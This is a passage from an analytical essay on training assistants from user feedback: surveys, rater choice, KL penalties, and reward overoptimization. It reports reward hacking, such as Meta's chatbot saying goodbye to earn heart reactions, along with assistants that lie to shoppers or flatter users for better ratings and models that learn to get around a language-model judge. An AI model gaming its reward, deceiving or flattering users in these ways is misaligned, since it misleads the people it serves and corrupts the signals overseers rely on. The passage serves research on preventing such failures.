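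Users often depend on the assistant for the facts they need to rate it, which seems to be a difference in kind from feeds. The customer who heard that a flight was booked could not see the booking tool except through the assistant, so a high rating was reasonable given what the customer knew. A feed selects claims that other people have made about the world and rarely reports on work it has done for the user. As assistants take on more tasks, users' dependence on the assistant's reports will matter more than persuasion does.

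The difference also makes the remedy harder to apply. Penalizing a recommender for changing its users' preferences requires an estimate of how those preferences would have changed without it. The 2022 simulation used a feed of randomly chosen items as this baseline. An assistant has no such baseline, because showing users random text would not be informative. A developer could compare the assistant's users with people who use an older model or no assistant. But the older model might flatter its users too, and people without an assistant will ask their friends, who may also influence their judgments.

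## Asking users directly, and training on their answers

A click shows that somebody opened a video, but not what they thought of it afterwards. Many large platforms now find out by showing a short question on a small random share of posts, then use the answers to estimate what everyone else would have said. A developer could do the same with an assistant's replies and get a fairer sample of opinion than the thumbs buttons provide. This might not reduce flattery, because people who enjoy flattery may also praise it when asked.

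### How a feed learns from a question

Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes how the company uses survey answers to train the recommender system for Reels, Facebook's short-video feed. Every day, the platform picks some viewing sessions at random and asks one question about a video the user has just seen: "To what extent does this video match your interests?" Users answer on a scale from 1 to 5. Engineers weight the answers to correct for who saw the question and who ignored it, reduce them to yes or no, and train a small model to predict which answer a user would give about a particular video.

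The small model's inputs are predictions that the main ranking model already makes, such as the chance of a like, so it can learn when a probable like goes with real interest and when it doesn't. Keeping it separate also helps because Meta collects only thousands of answers a day, and everyone's clicks would swamp them if engineers trained one big model on both.

The last step is to add the prediction to the ranking score. Yu, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *USM*, give TikTok's formula:

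final score = w₁ × p(answer 1) + w₂ × p(answer 2) + … + other scores

Each p is the predicted chance that the user would pick a particular answer, and the other scores are the usual predictions of likes, follows and so on. In the invented feed at the start, a teasing headline scored 1.40 and a careful explainer 1.36. Suppose the chance that the user would call each one worth their time is 0.3 for the headline and 0.6 for the explainer. Giving that answer a weight of 0.5 raises the scores to 1.55 and 1.66, so the explainer moves to the top.

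TikTok mostly uses its surveys to catch bad videos. The model predicts complaints, for example that a video is sexually suggestive or that the user didn't like it, so the weights on those answers are presumably negative. After the launch, user reports fell by 1.75% and dislikes by 2.57%.

A platform can rank videos by predicting how users would answer a question that most of them never see. Jonathan Stray, who helped write the workshop paper on ranking signals, told Hendrix (2024), in *Ranking Content On Signals Other Than User Engagement*, that this uses the same technology as predicting whether users will click.

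### What surveys have changed in feeds

Five of the seven platforms at the 2023 workshop were already using surveys about individual posts, according to Cunningham and colleagues. One of them reported that its predictions of survey answers typically correlate with the actual answers at about 0.2. Squaring that gives 0.04, so the predictions account for about 4% of the variation in answers.

That is low, but some of the other 96% is unpredictable, since the same person might give a video a 3 today and a 4 tomorrow. Weak predictions are also more useful when there are many candidates to choose from. If predictions and answers both follow bell curves and a feed shows only the top tenth of videos by predicted answer, the real answers for those videos will average about 0.35 standard deviations above the average for all videos (0.2 × 1.75). But part of the correlation may be useless for ranking.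 Some people give everything a 5, and a model can easily predict this, but doing so raises the predicted answers for all of that user's candidates equally and leaves their order unchanged.

In 2020, Facebook used predicted answers to a "worth your time" question to help rank political posts. Over a 15-day test, views of misinformation fell by 12%. This is probably the most striking published result for surveys in feeds, but the test covered only political content and was too short to show whether the gain lasted.

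Meta reports broader gains from the Reels survey. Its previous rule for guessing people's interests was right only 48.3% of the time when it labelled a video as a match, and the survey model raised this to 63.2%. In A/B tests with over 10 million users, high survey ratings rose by 5.4%, total engagement rose by 5.2%, and violations of the platform's content rules fell by 0.34%. These are the company's own figures, without margins of error. The rise in survey ratings is the least informative, because Meta had trained the system to predict answers to that question. The fall in violations is much smaller but comes from a separate measure.

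The workshop participants knew of no clear public evidence that survey terms help retention, although several had seen signs of it privately. Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues have since published some in *Retentive Relevance*. The researchers, all at Meta, asked users of a video feed in 18 countries three different questions and collected 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each. They then tried to predict whether each user would come back the next day, first from behaviour alone and then with the survey answer added.

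| Survey answer added to behavioural data | Correct predictions of next-day return |
|---|---|
| None | 78.0% |
| Whether the video was worth the user's time | 78.0% |
| How well the video matched the user's interests | 78.2% |
| How likely the user was to return for more posts like it | 83.0% |

Only the last question helped. But someone about to board a long flight will say they are unlikely to return however good the video was, so some of the five-point gain probably reflects users' plans rather than the video. The live test is consistent with this. Bakhshi and colleagues trained a model to predict answers to the last question and used it in ranking for 14 days. Sessions per user rose by 0.030%, with a margin of error of 0.026. Complaints changed much more, with reported content down 1.36% and "not interested" clicks down about 2.6%.

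Their ranking rule is worth copying because it changes a video's score only when the prediction is fairly confident. A video gets a fixed boost if its predicted chance of a positive answer is above 0.76. If the chance is below 0.38, the video gets a demotion, which is larger for lower chances. Between those thresholds, the score doesn't change. The team also left neutral answers out of the training data because including them made the predictions worse.

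### Choosing the words

The question about returning predicts retention best because it is about retention. It is a sensible choice for a company that wants to know whether people will come back. But a developer who trained a chat assistant on the answers to avoid training on return visits would still be doing so indirectly. The candidate known as HH, which users liked and came back to in OpenAI's tests, would probably have scored well on this question.

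Small changes in wording also matter. Workshop participants had often found significant differences between asking whether a post makes you angry and whether it would make people angry, and between asking whether you like a post and whether it is "good for the world". They also struggled to get ratings other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is too low a bar to separate good from very good, because nearly everything meets it. YouTube at one point addressed this by offering one negative option, "not good", and four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

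A more serious problem is that people often rate misinformation as "informative" or worth their time, because a false claim seems informative to someone who believes it. This is consistent with the 12% fall in misinformation that came from a "worth your time" question. The question only had to improve on the existing ranking, and it could do that even if many false posts still scored well.

Cunningham and colleagues report that survey answers usually rise with other measures of quality, partly because platforms tried different wordings and looked for ones that agreed with the quality scores they already had. Former Facebook employees have said the company chose "good for the world" because the answers tracked its other measures of misinformation. Users do answer such a question honestly, but the workshop paper notes that a platform can use an innocuous question chosen this way to justify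 a more controversial intervention.

### People ask for what agrees with them

Surveys are supposed to capture stated preference, what people say they want when they stop to think. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, compared stated preference with engagement on Twitter. For each of 806 users, they collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's ranking would have shown and the ten newest tweets from accounts the user followed. The users saw these tweets in shuffled order and said, for each one, whether they wanted to see others like it.

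Overall, people slightly preferred the tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking picked to the newest ones, by 0.06 standard deviations. For political tweets, they preferred the newest ones, by 0.18 standard deviations. The ranking also favoured tweets expressing anger and hostility towards the other political side, and its political tweets left readers feeling worse about that side. So what people engaged with differed modestly from what they said they preferred, at least for political tweets.

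The researchers then rebuilt each person's feed from the tweets that person said they wanted. The new feeds were less angry and less partisan. But almost all of the reduction in hostility came from removing attacks on the reader's own side, because people had mostly asked not to hear from their opponents. Attacks on the other side stayed about as common as before.

This weakens the case for using surveys to cure sycophancy, since wanting to hear one's own side is close to wanting to hear that one is right. The sample was younger and more Democratic than Twitter users as a whole, and each feed drew on only about twenty tweets, half of them chosen for engagement. With a larger pool, people might have picked civil tweets from the other side. Many tweets tied on stated preference, so Milli and colleagues also tried breaking the ties in favour of less hostile tweets. Hostility fell sharply, and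 the tilt towards the reader's own side did not grow.

### Whom to ask about an assistant

An assistant's developer can start with the same random sampling. In an invented example, an assistant sends a million replies in a day, and 80% of them satisfy the user. Users press a thumbs button on 0.1% of replies, which gives the developer 1,000 labels. The developer also shows a question under a random 1% of replies, and users answer 10% of those questions, adding another 1,000 labels.

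| | Thumbs button | Random question |
|---|---|---|
| Replies on which users could respond | 1,000,000 | 10,000 |
| Response rate when satisfied | 0.05% | 9% |
| Response rate when dissatisfied | 0.3% | 14% |
| Positive labels | 400 | 720 |
| Negative labels | 600 | 280 |
| Apparent satisfaction | 40% | 72% |

The button gives a badly wrong figure because annoyed users are six times as likely to press it. If delighted users pressed it more, the error would run the other way. The random question is much more accurate because the developer chose when to ask it, but its result is still eight points off the true 80% because annoyed users are also more likely to answer. With 1,000 answers, the random error is only about three points either way, and collecting 10,000 would shrink that error but leave the eight-point gap.

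Weighting can help if the developer knows something about the people who stay silent. Yu and colleagues train a second model to predict whether a user will answer a survey, and weight each answer by the inverse of that probability. Suppose that half of the 10,000 questions go to regular users, of whom 16% answer, and half to occasional users, of whom 4% answer. The developer gets 800 answers from regular users and 200 from occasional users. If 90% of the regular users and 60% of the occasional users who answer are satisfied, the raw satisfaction rate is 84%. After weighting, each regular user's answer counts for 6.25 people and each occasional user's for 25, and the rate falls to 75%.

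The weighted estimate is correct only if the occasional users who answered resemble the ones who didn't. It will be wrong if the unhappiest of them closed the window before the question appeared. Weighting also makes the estimate noisier, because a few answers account for much of the total. The 1,000 answers here give about as much precision as 640 unweighted ones.

A random sample of replies also differs from a random sample of people. Somebody who sends 200 messages a week is a hundred times as likely to get a question as somebody who sends two. If the developer wants to know how people in general fare, it should sample users at random first, and then one conversation from each.

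Random sampling is poor at finding rare harm. In the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues examined, severe potential to distort a user's beliefs appeared in 0.076% of cases, so a random sample of a thousand conversations would contain fewer than one on average. A developer can ask users more often in risky areas such as relationship advice, then reduce the weight of those answers by the same factor when computing overall figures.

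### What to ask about, and when

On a video feed, the obvious thing to ask users about is the video they just finished. The choice is less obvious for an assistant, because a conversation might run to forty replies and the user's problem may last for weeks.

Users' answers about a single reply are the easiest to train on, since reinforcement learning already scores individual replies. They suit faults the user can see at once, such as misreading the question or going on too long. An answer about the whole conversation better reflects whether the user got what they came for, but the developer then has to decide which replies were responsible for it. Giving every reply the same score is simple but adds a lot of noise.

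People also remember some moments far better than others. *Can Psychological Heuristics Enable Long Term Optimization* tests several psychological rules for finding the most memorable moments of a viewing session on Facebook Reels. The most effective was the peak–end rule, the idea that people judge an experience largely by its most intense moment and its ending. If the same is true of chats, an assistant trained on answers about whole conversations could raise its score with a warm goodbye. Asking some users about a reply from the middle of the conversation would make it harder to raise the score this way.

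Questions about a whole week or about life in general are poorly suited to training, and platforms' experience suggests that the answers barely change. Two platforms at the workshop used surveys of overall satisfaction to judge their products, and the participants agreed that most ranking changes were too small to show up in them. Effects on well-being or political polarization were typically below 0.05 standard deviations after one to six months. By the usual standards of evidence, a developer needs about 6,300 answers in each of two groups to detect an effect of 0.05 standard deviations, and about 157,000 in each to detect an effect of 0.01.

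Narrower questions did better. Facebook and Instagram have regularly asked people whether they met particular problems, such as bullying or misinformation, in the past seven days. In another study, Instagram found that hiding like counts reduced unhappy comparisons with other people by 2% but had no measurable effect on general well-being. The developer of an assistant could ask users whether, in the past seven days, it told them something they later found to be false. The answers would mainly help the developer compare whole models, for instance with a long-term holdout.

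Developers should word their questions to ask about things users can know. "Did the code run?" is a better question than "Was this a good answer?" because users can answer it without trusting the assistant. Asking for general approval risks rewarding flattery. In experiments by Cheng and colleagues, the participants who rated sycophantic replies higher did so deliberately, when asked for a rating, which casts doubt on the idea that users favor flattery only when they click hastily.

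The developer could look for a question on which candid replies score higher than flattering ones. One candidate is whether the other person in a quarrel would find the advice fair. To test it, the developer would show people pairs of replies that experts had already classed as candid or flattering, and keep the question only if the candid ones scored higher. Platforms did much the same when they tested wordings against their quality scores, and the same objection applies, that users' answers would partly reflect a standard the developer had set beforehand. The developer ought to disclose this. It would also need to monitor what the assistant learned from the question, because if users are asked whether the assistant challenged them, for example, a model can get them to say yes by raising pointless objections.

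### Putting the answers into the reward

The procedure used for feeds applies fairly directly to assistants. The developer trains a separate model to predict the survey answer for any reply, then uses that prediction in the reward in place of the thumbs signal, alongside correctness and safety. If the developer keeps both signals, the thumbs data may dominate because it is plentiful and easy to collect, as clicks do in a feed.

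Before training on the predictions, the developer should check that they distinguish between replies to the same prompt. A model can predict ratings well overall by learning that programmers tend to give higher ratings than people with tax problems. That doesn't help in training, which compares several replies to one person's question. To test the model on such comparisons, the developer can give different replies to similar users with similar questions, collect their ratings, and measure how often the model picks the reply that users rated higher.

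It may also be wise to borrow the neutral zone from Bakhshi and colleagues, so that the survey term counts only when the prediction is confident. After each round of training, the developer asks a new random sample of users the survey question. If the predicted answers have improved but the real ones haven't, the assistant has learned to exploit the predictor's errors.

### Rating advice after trying it

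A shopper wants a television with 8K resolution. None of the three on sale has it, but the assistant says that two do. The shopper is delighted, gives the assistant the top rating, and buys one. The rating is sincere, but it would have been very different a week later, once the shopper had found out that the television wasn't 8K.

*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this delay matters, using simulated shops in which the assistant could see every product's features and the shopper had to ask about them. A larger language model played the shopper, chose what to buy and rated the assistant. It gave the rating either straight after the conversation or after learning something about how the purchase had turned out.

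The researchers also computed what they call true utility. A shopper who buys nothing gets 0, and one who buys a product without the required feature gets −1. Otherwise the score is the price of the cheapest suitable product divided by the price paid, so paying $1,250 when the cheapest suitable one cost $1,000 scores 0.8. They put the ratings on a scale from −1 to 1 to compare them with true utility.

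A small model trained by reinforcement learning on immediate ratings reached a nearly perfect average satisfaction rating of 0.97, but its true utility was −0.71, meaning its shoppers would have done better to buy nothing. Training the same model on ratings given with hindsight lowered its average satisfaction rating to 0.41 and raised its true utility to 0.18.

Let s be the actual state of the world, such as which features the television has, and U(s) how well the purchase turns out in that state. A shopper who rates at once can only average U(s) over what they currently believe about s, and the assistant can raise that average by changing those beliefs, for instance by lying about the resolution. A shopper who rates afterwards judges the actual s, which the lie did not affect. Rating afterwards still works if the outcome is simulated, as long as the simulator doesn't see what the assistant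 claimed. The simulator can even be fairly poor, since true utility was still positive, at 0.12, when the small assistant model itself did the simulating.

Liang and colleagues then tested two finished assistants on 200 people. Each participant shopped with one assistant, rated it, and decided whether to buy. Buyers then found out whether the product met their requirement, and everyone rated their assistant again.

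| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the chat (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

Right after the chat, people rated the two assistants almost equally, with the worse one slightly ahead, so an A/B test using those ratings would not have identified the better assistant. For the worse assistant, these ratings did not correlate significantly with how well people had done.

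This is good evidence that timing matters, but it has limits. People only evaluated the finished assistants, which had been trained with a simulated shopper. Participants also chose from a short menu of questions and read prepared answers. Most importantly, shopping has an outcome that anyone can check. When a man asks for advice about his brother, no product table contains the answer, and a simulator would have to predict how the brother will react. If the simulator was trained on much the same text as the assistant, it may be too optimistic in the same places.

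For real advice, the developer can wait before asking the user about it. How long to wait depends on how quickly the consequences arrive. One evening is enough for advice about a television. When the consequences unfold over many weeks, and each week matters 0.9 times as much as the one before, up to 35% of the total value is still to come after ten weeks, and about 4% after thirty.

Waiting also has drawbacks. People hurt by the advice may have cancelled their accounts, so the answers will look too good. Users whom the assistant persuaded may also stay persuaded, so it is again safer to ask about facts than opinions. A follow-up could ask whether the user sent the message the assistant drafted, and whether they later apologized for it. The answers also arrive months after the developer trained the model that gave the advice, so they are more useful for the next reward model than for the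 current one.

### Whose judgment should count

Given these difficulties, developers may prefer to pay people to judge replies, or to have those raters apply a written definition of a good reply. Search engines have long done this. Google gives its paid raters about 200 pages of guidelines, and most of the platforms at the workshop put substantial weight on quality scores that don't depend on the user.

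Paid raters may be better judges than users because they have time to check a claim and no personal stake in the conversation. OpenAI's expert testers were right to doubt the April 2025 update that ordinary users seemed to like. But that is only one case, and raters do no better than their instructions allow. For example, although the annotators for Meta's chat characters were also trained, their task was to pick the more engaging reply.

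Users know things that no rater can find in a transcript. An accountant can see that tax advice is wrong, but not that the user wanted a two-line answer because she was on the phone to the tax office. Cunningham and colleagues similarly argue that classifiers built on outside labels can miss harassment, because whether a message feels threatening depends on who sent it and what happened before. A company that overrules its users about what is good for them also needs a better justification than having written the guidelines itself. People have disagreements about politics and family life that expertise will not settle.

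Users can also state a preference before the conversation starts. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Long Term User Value* (2025) describes controls and settings as the most robust guide to what users value in the long term, where such data exist, but notes that only a fraction of people use them. On most feeds, at most a few percent of users do. The controls people use tend to be simple. When Facebook began using clicks on the small X beside each post in its ranking, "worth your time" answers improved by 3.3%. An assistant could offer a setting such as "tell me when you think I'm wrong". If a user chose it in January, the assistant's replies in June could be judged against that choice, which those replies could not have influenced.

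Much of the dispute goes away if each group judges only what it can know. Users can report whether the reply answered their question and whether the advice worked. Paid experts can check facts, and a written standard can rule out conduct that the developer won't accept even when the user is satisfied, such as telling a customer that a failed booking went through. Some workshop participants expected language models to make this sort of labelling much cheaper, but experiments by Williams and colleagues showed that an assistant can learn to get around a language-model judge.

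It also matters how the developer combines user and expert judgments. In a weighted sum, enough user approval can outweigh a factual error. Suppose a false but pleasing reply gets 0.9 from users and 0.3 from experts, and an accurate one gets 0.5 and 0.6. With equal weights, the false reply wins by 1.2 to 1.1. If the developer instead requires an expert score of at least 0.5 before considering user scores, the false reply is rejected. This minimum is stricter than the tie-break that Milli and colleagues used, in which the standard mattered only when users were indifferent. A minimum seems right for facts but much harder to defend for tone.

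Users and experts will still disagree about some replies, and the developer can learn from which subjects those disagreements concern. If users keep giving high ratings to replies that experts reject, and most of those replies are about one subject, such as whether to leave a partner, then users' ratings on that subject are poor training data, however carefully the developer words the question.

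## Limiting how far training moves a model from its starting point

Surveys and expert raters can improve the reward, but they can't make it perfect. Its remaining errors matter more the harder a developer trains on it, so developers can also limit how far training moves the model from its starting point.

In a feed, engineers can do this by hand, either by capping a weight or by allowing only small changes from the current ranker at each launch. In the invented feed, the careful explainer led the teasing headline by 1.66 to 1.55 once the score included the survey prediction. Suppose the engineers now want to raise the weight on clicks above its current value of 1. If they allow a rise of at most 20% per launch, the weight can go to 1.2, then 1.44, then 1.73, and at the third launch the headline ranks above the explainer again. A cap of 1.5 would keep the explainer ahead no matter how many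 launches follow.

An assistant's weights disappear into the model during training, so its developer limits the change in the model's behaviour instead.

### How the KL penalty works

The base policy, π₀, is the model before this round of training. It gives each possible reply y to a prompt some probability π₀(y). Training produces a new policy π, and the KL divergence measures how far π has moved:

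KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(y) × log(π(y)/π₀(y))

The sum runs over all replies, and natural logarithms give the result in nats. The divergence is zero if the two policies are identical. If the base model gives a reply 5% of the time and the new model always gives it, the divergence is log 20, or about 3 nats.

The developer then trains the model to maximize

Σ π(y) × r(y) − β × KL(π‖π₀)

where r(y) is the reward for a reply and β sets the strength of the penalty. This problem has an exact solution:

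π\*(y) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

Here Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why this is the best policy, we can take logarithms and rearrange to get r(y) = β × log(π\*(y)/π₀(y)) + β × log Z. Substituting this into the objective gives β × log Z − β × KL(π‖π\*). The first term is the same for every policy. The second is never positive and is zero only when π equals π\*. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) calls this solution exponential tilting, though its β is the inverse of the one here.

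Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a business plan, and the base model gives a plain reply 70% of the time, a warm one 25% of the time and a flattering one 5% of the time. A reward model trained on users' ratings scores these replies 0.2, 0.5 and 1.0. With β = 1, the weights are 0.70 × e^0.2 = 0.855, 0.25 × e^0.5 = 0.412 and 0.05 × e^1 = 0.136, which add up to 1.403. The flattering share therefore rises from 5% to 0.136/1.403, or 9.7%.

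| | Plain | Warm | Flattering | KL from base (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base policy | 70.0% | 25.0% | 5.0% | 0 |
| β = 1 | 60.9% | 29.4% | 9.7% | 0.03 |
| β = 0.25 | 25.4% | 30.1% | 44.5% | 0.77 |
| β = 0.1 | 0.5% | 3.2% | 96.3% | 2.76 |

If the reward model scores flattery highest, training increases the share of flattering responses at every value of β. A stronger penalty only makes the increase smaller.

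β also means little without the scale of the rewards, because the solution depends on the two only through the ratio r/β. Doubling every reward while leaving β unchanged has the same effect as halving β. An outsider who wants to know how far a model has moved should therefore ask for the divergence as well as β.

### Small steps add up

Developers update assistants many times. If each update starts from the previous release and measures the penalty from that release, the exponentials multiply. After four updates with β = 1 and the same reward, the probability of a reply is proportional to

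π₀(y) × exp(r(y)) × exp(r(y)) × exp(r(y)) × exp(r(y)) = π₀(y) × exp(r(y)/0.25)

The flattering share rises from 5% to 9.7%, 17.6%, 29.5% and finally 44.5% over four updates, although the developer never loosened the penalty. One update with β = 0.25 would produce exactly the same final share.

The usual measurements, which compare each release with the one before, would not reveal the problem. The four divergences are 0.03, 0.04, 0.05 and 0.06 nats, which add up to 0.17, but the final model is 0.77 nats from the original. Divergence grows roughly with the square of distance, so four equal steps in one direction produce 16 times the divergence of one step.

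If the developer instead measures every update from the original model, the flattering share stays at 9.7% after any number of updates, as long as the reward doesn't change. In practice it does, because developers retrain reward models on new data. With a moving anchor, the final policy then depends on the sum of all the rewards. Errors that vary between rounds partly cancel, but a preference for flattery that recurs in every round accumulates.

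A fixed anchor holds back good changes as well as bad ones. For example, a model that has become much better at explaining tax forms has also moved further from the original. The developer will eventually want to move the anchor, and should do so deliberately, after checking the new one for flattery, rather than automatically at each release.

Training recipes published in 2026 differ on whether to penalize a model for moving away from a reference model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, still includes a KL penalty in its description of training on human preferences. Several smaller projects use GRPO, which samples a group of replies to one prompt and favours those that score above the group's average. *ReviewGuard* (2026), which trains a model for peer review, keeps a penalty of 0.1 to a frozen reference, and *GRPO Training Dynamics for Small Language Models*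 (2026) also penalizes departures from a fixed reference. But *Fine-Tuning Small Reasoning Models for Quantum Field Theory* (2026) omits the penalty, and *Aryabhata 2* (2026), which covers a model for science and mathematics problems, drops it because the two graphics processors used did not have enough memory for two models.

Both projects that dropped the penalty train models by rewarding correct answers to technical questions. Correct answers are harder to fake than a user's approval, so their choice is weak evidence that an assistant trained on thumbs ratings could do without the penalty. Both are also small research projects, and the largest developers may do something else.

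Some recipes have a KL term that does not protect against gradual drift. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) measures the penalty in its GRPO baseline from a recent snapshot of the model, because its controlled experiments train from scratch and have no separate reference model. The term helped stability, since training without it collapsed on tasks that gave a reward only at the end. But because the snapshot moves with the model, the penalty limits how fast the model changes, not how far it moves in total. Clipping, a common technique that stops any single training step from changing the model too much, has the same limitation.

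### Meta's experiment with Love reactions

Meta ran the best public test of these limits on real user feedback. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained versions of the Meta AI chatbot to earn more "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can leave by pressing and holding on a reply. Users leave one on about 0.1% of replies.

The researchers chose hearts partly because of their link to retention, defined as being active 8 to 14 days after the first day of use. After controlling for how much people used the chatbot on the first day, they found that a 10-percentage-point higher share of hearts that day was associated with 8% higher odds of retention, compared with 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down. The link may not be causal, since people who already like the chatbot may both leave hearts and come back.

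They then trained a reward model on a million examples to predict the chance of a heart. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, none of them trained to earn hearts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the results of A/B tests. But the model was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and it sometimes gave justified refusals lower scores, because users seldom leave a heart when the chatbot refuses a request.

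Han and colleagues trained three candidates from a version of Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters, using a KL penalty to keep each one close to the base model. All three had weights of 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and differed only in the weight on predicted hearts. Users were then randomly assigned to one of the candidates, and each candidate received at least a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
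|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on predicted hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in heart reactions | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The helpfulness figures come from a reward model trained on expert annotators' choices, so they don't directly measure how much the replies helped. Safety scores also fell, by similar amounts in both candidates.

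The goodbyes are a clear case of reward hacking, raising the measured reward without delivering what it was meant to represent. People often leave a heart as they end a conversation, and in the training data a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get one. So the model learned to end conversations. The aggressive candidate repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was typing gibberish. Both candidates trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

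Han and colleagues classed the moderate candidate as free of visible hacking, which seems generous. Its rise in goodbyes was more than 60% of the aggressive candidate's, while its gain in hearts was about a third as large.

Goodbyes can explain only a little of that gain, however. If the extra ones received hearts at twice the normal rate, as the earlier ones did, they would raise the total by about 2%, and the other 26 points must have come from elsewhere. The replies had become more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, but they had not become longer. The gains were largest in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Some users may have benefited from a warmer chatbot, but we can't distinguish that benefit from the effect of flattery by counting hearts or return visits.

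The KL penalty did not stop the rise in goodbyes because the rise added so little divergence. Raising the share of replies with "bye" from 0.72% to 2.8% requires a divergence of only 0.017 nats per reply, less than the smallest change in the table of plain, warm and flattering replies. A penalty strong enough to prevent this would have prevented nearly every improvement too. The problem is more serious for agents because a rare action can do lasting damage.

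The evidence for the smaller gain, 9.7%, is also weaker than it looks. The significance test gives p = 0.034, but it treats each prompt as independent. The researchers randomized users, and a user who tends to leave hearts may leave several, so prompts from the same user may be correlated. If each user sent ten prompts and that correlation were just 0.02, the variance would be 18% higher and the result would no longer be significant at the 5% level. The 28% gain would remain significant unless the variance were about nine times as high, so it is probably real.

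The 28% rise in hearts is weak evidence about retention, though, because from a base of 0.1% it is an increase of only 0.028 percentage points. Even if hearts caused people to return, and the link found on the first day held for everyone, that increase would raise the odds of retention by about 0.02%.

### Why more training eventually makes replies worse

If the plain, warm and flattering replies in the earlier example have true values to the user of 0.4, 0.7 and 0.2, the base policy has an average value of 0.465. With β = 1, the average rises slightly to 0.469, because the gain from more warm replies exceeds the loss from more flattering ones. Lowering β further leads to what researchers call overoptimization, in which the measured reward keeps rising while the average true value falls, here to 0.401 at β = 0.25 and 0.217 at β = 0.1.

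Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) made the first careful measurements of the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human labels are expensive, they used a large reward model as a stand-in for human judgment and trained smaller reward models on its labels. They then optimized a language model against the smaller reward models, using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n sampling, which generates n replies and keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

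Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model. The true score, as judged by the large reward model, followed these curves:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (a − b × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (a − b × log d)

The numbers a and b depend on the reward model. Both curves rise to a peak and then fall. Best-of-n peaks at d = a/(2b) and returns to its starting score at twice that distance, which is four times the divergence. Reinforcement learning peaks at d = exp(a/b − 1) and returns to its starting score at about 7.4 times the divergence at its peak. The team fitted the best-of-n curve on n up to 1,000 and then correctly predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

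The fall in true reward comes from replies unlike those the developer used to train the reward model. If longer answers were better throughout the training data, for example, the reward model may also favour answers that go on for pages. Random error in the reward model cannot explain the fall. If the measured reward is the true reward plus independent, normally distributed noise of the same variance, each extra point of measured reward still brings half a point of true reward on average.

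Larger reward models and more training data made the fall gentler. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in training methods that skip the separate reward model. It fits Gao and colleagues' curve for reinforcement learning to these methods, and reports that correcting for response length did not remove the effect.

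Collecting more thumbs ratings lets a developer safely optimize a model further, but the safe amount grows slowly, according to a theoretical model by Aouad and colleagues. In their model, rewards follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a policy with a divergence of K nats from the base can gain at most σ√(2K) over it. Half a nat allows a gain of one standard deviation, and two nats allow two. The number of comparisons, M, sets a second ceiling on the gain, which grows with the square root of log M, so the sensible divergence budget grows with log M.

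Under that rule, going from a thousand comparisons to a million only doubles the budget and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Experiments with 600 to 300,000 comparisons supported the rule. It closely fitted the results for the smallest reward model (R² of 0.992), but a plain logarithm fitted those results almost as well. A large reward model again took the place of the humans, and the researchers selected among existing replies instead of training a new policy.

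The bigger weakness of all these experiments for user feedback is that they define the judge's ratings as the truth. Gao and colleagues note that their set-up does not capture people choosing answers that merely appear to be what they want. In Meta's live test, the aggressive candidate earned more real hearts than the moderate one, so it had not passed the peak of the curve for hearts. A developer looking only at that curve would have kept going, even though helpfulness had already fallen 16%. To find the right place to stop, a developer has to plot the curve using a measure that isn't part of the training, such as expert ratings or users' reports of how the advice turned out.

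Collecting fresh data has the same limitation. Collecting new ratings and training a new reward model k times during training raises the final score by b × d × log k under Gao and colleagues' formula, if a and b stay constant. This corrects a reward model that predicts people's ratings wrongly, but it doesn't help when people sincerely rate flattery highly.

### Rare replies with enormous scores

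A KL penalty can also fail when the reward model gives a few replies enormous scores. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of extreme values falls more slowly than any exponential curve. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that if the reward has a heavy tail under the base policy, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL divergence from that policy stays arbitrarily close to zero.

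A model can raise its average reward by producing extreme replies only occasionally. Suppose it gives replies that score above t in a fraction 1/t of cases and otherwise behaves like the base model. Those replies alone contribute at least 1 to the average reward. The table gives the divergence this requires in two invented cases. The base model's chance of scoring above t is 1/t³ in the first case (a heavy tail) and e^(−t) in the second (a light tail).

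| Score t | How often the model exceeds it | KL, heavy tail | KL, light tail |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 in 10 | 0.37 | 0.67 |
| 100 | 1 in 100 | 0.08 | 0.94 |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

With the heavy tail, the penalty nearly vanishes as the scores become more extreme. If the huge scores are mistakes, the model is no more useful than the base model and occasionally produces nonsense, yet its average reward looks excellent. With a light tail, the divergence stays close to 1, so the penalty still works.

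Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models and found that the scores mostly looked light-tailed. They also searched for strings with unusually high scores. The best one was so improbable that using it in 1% of replies would require a divergence of about 13 nats, and this would raise the average reward by less than 0.03. They could search only a tiny part of possible text, so more extreme cases may exist.

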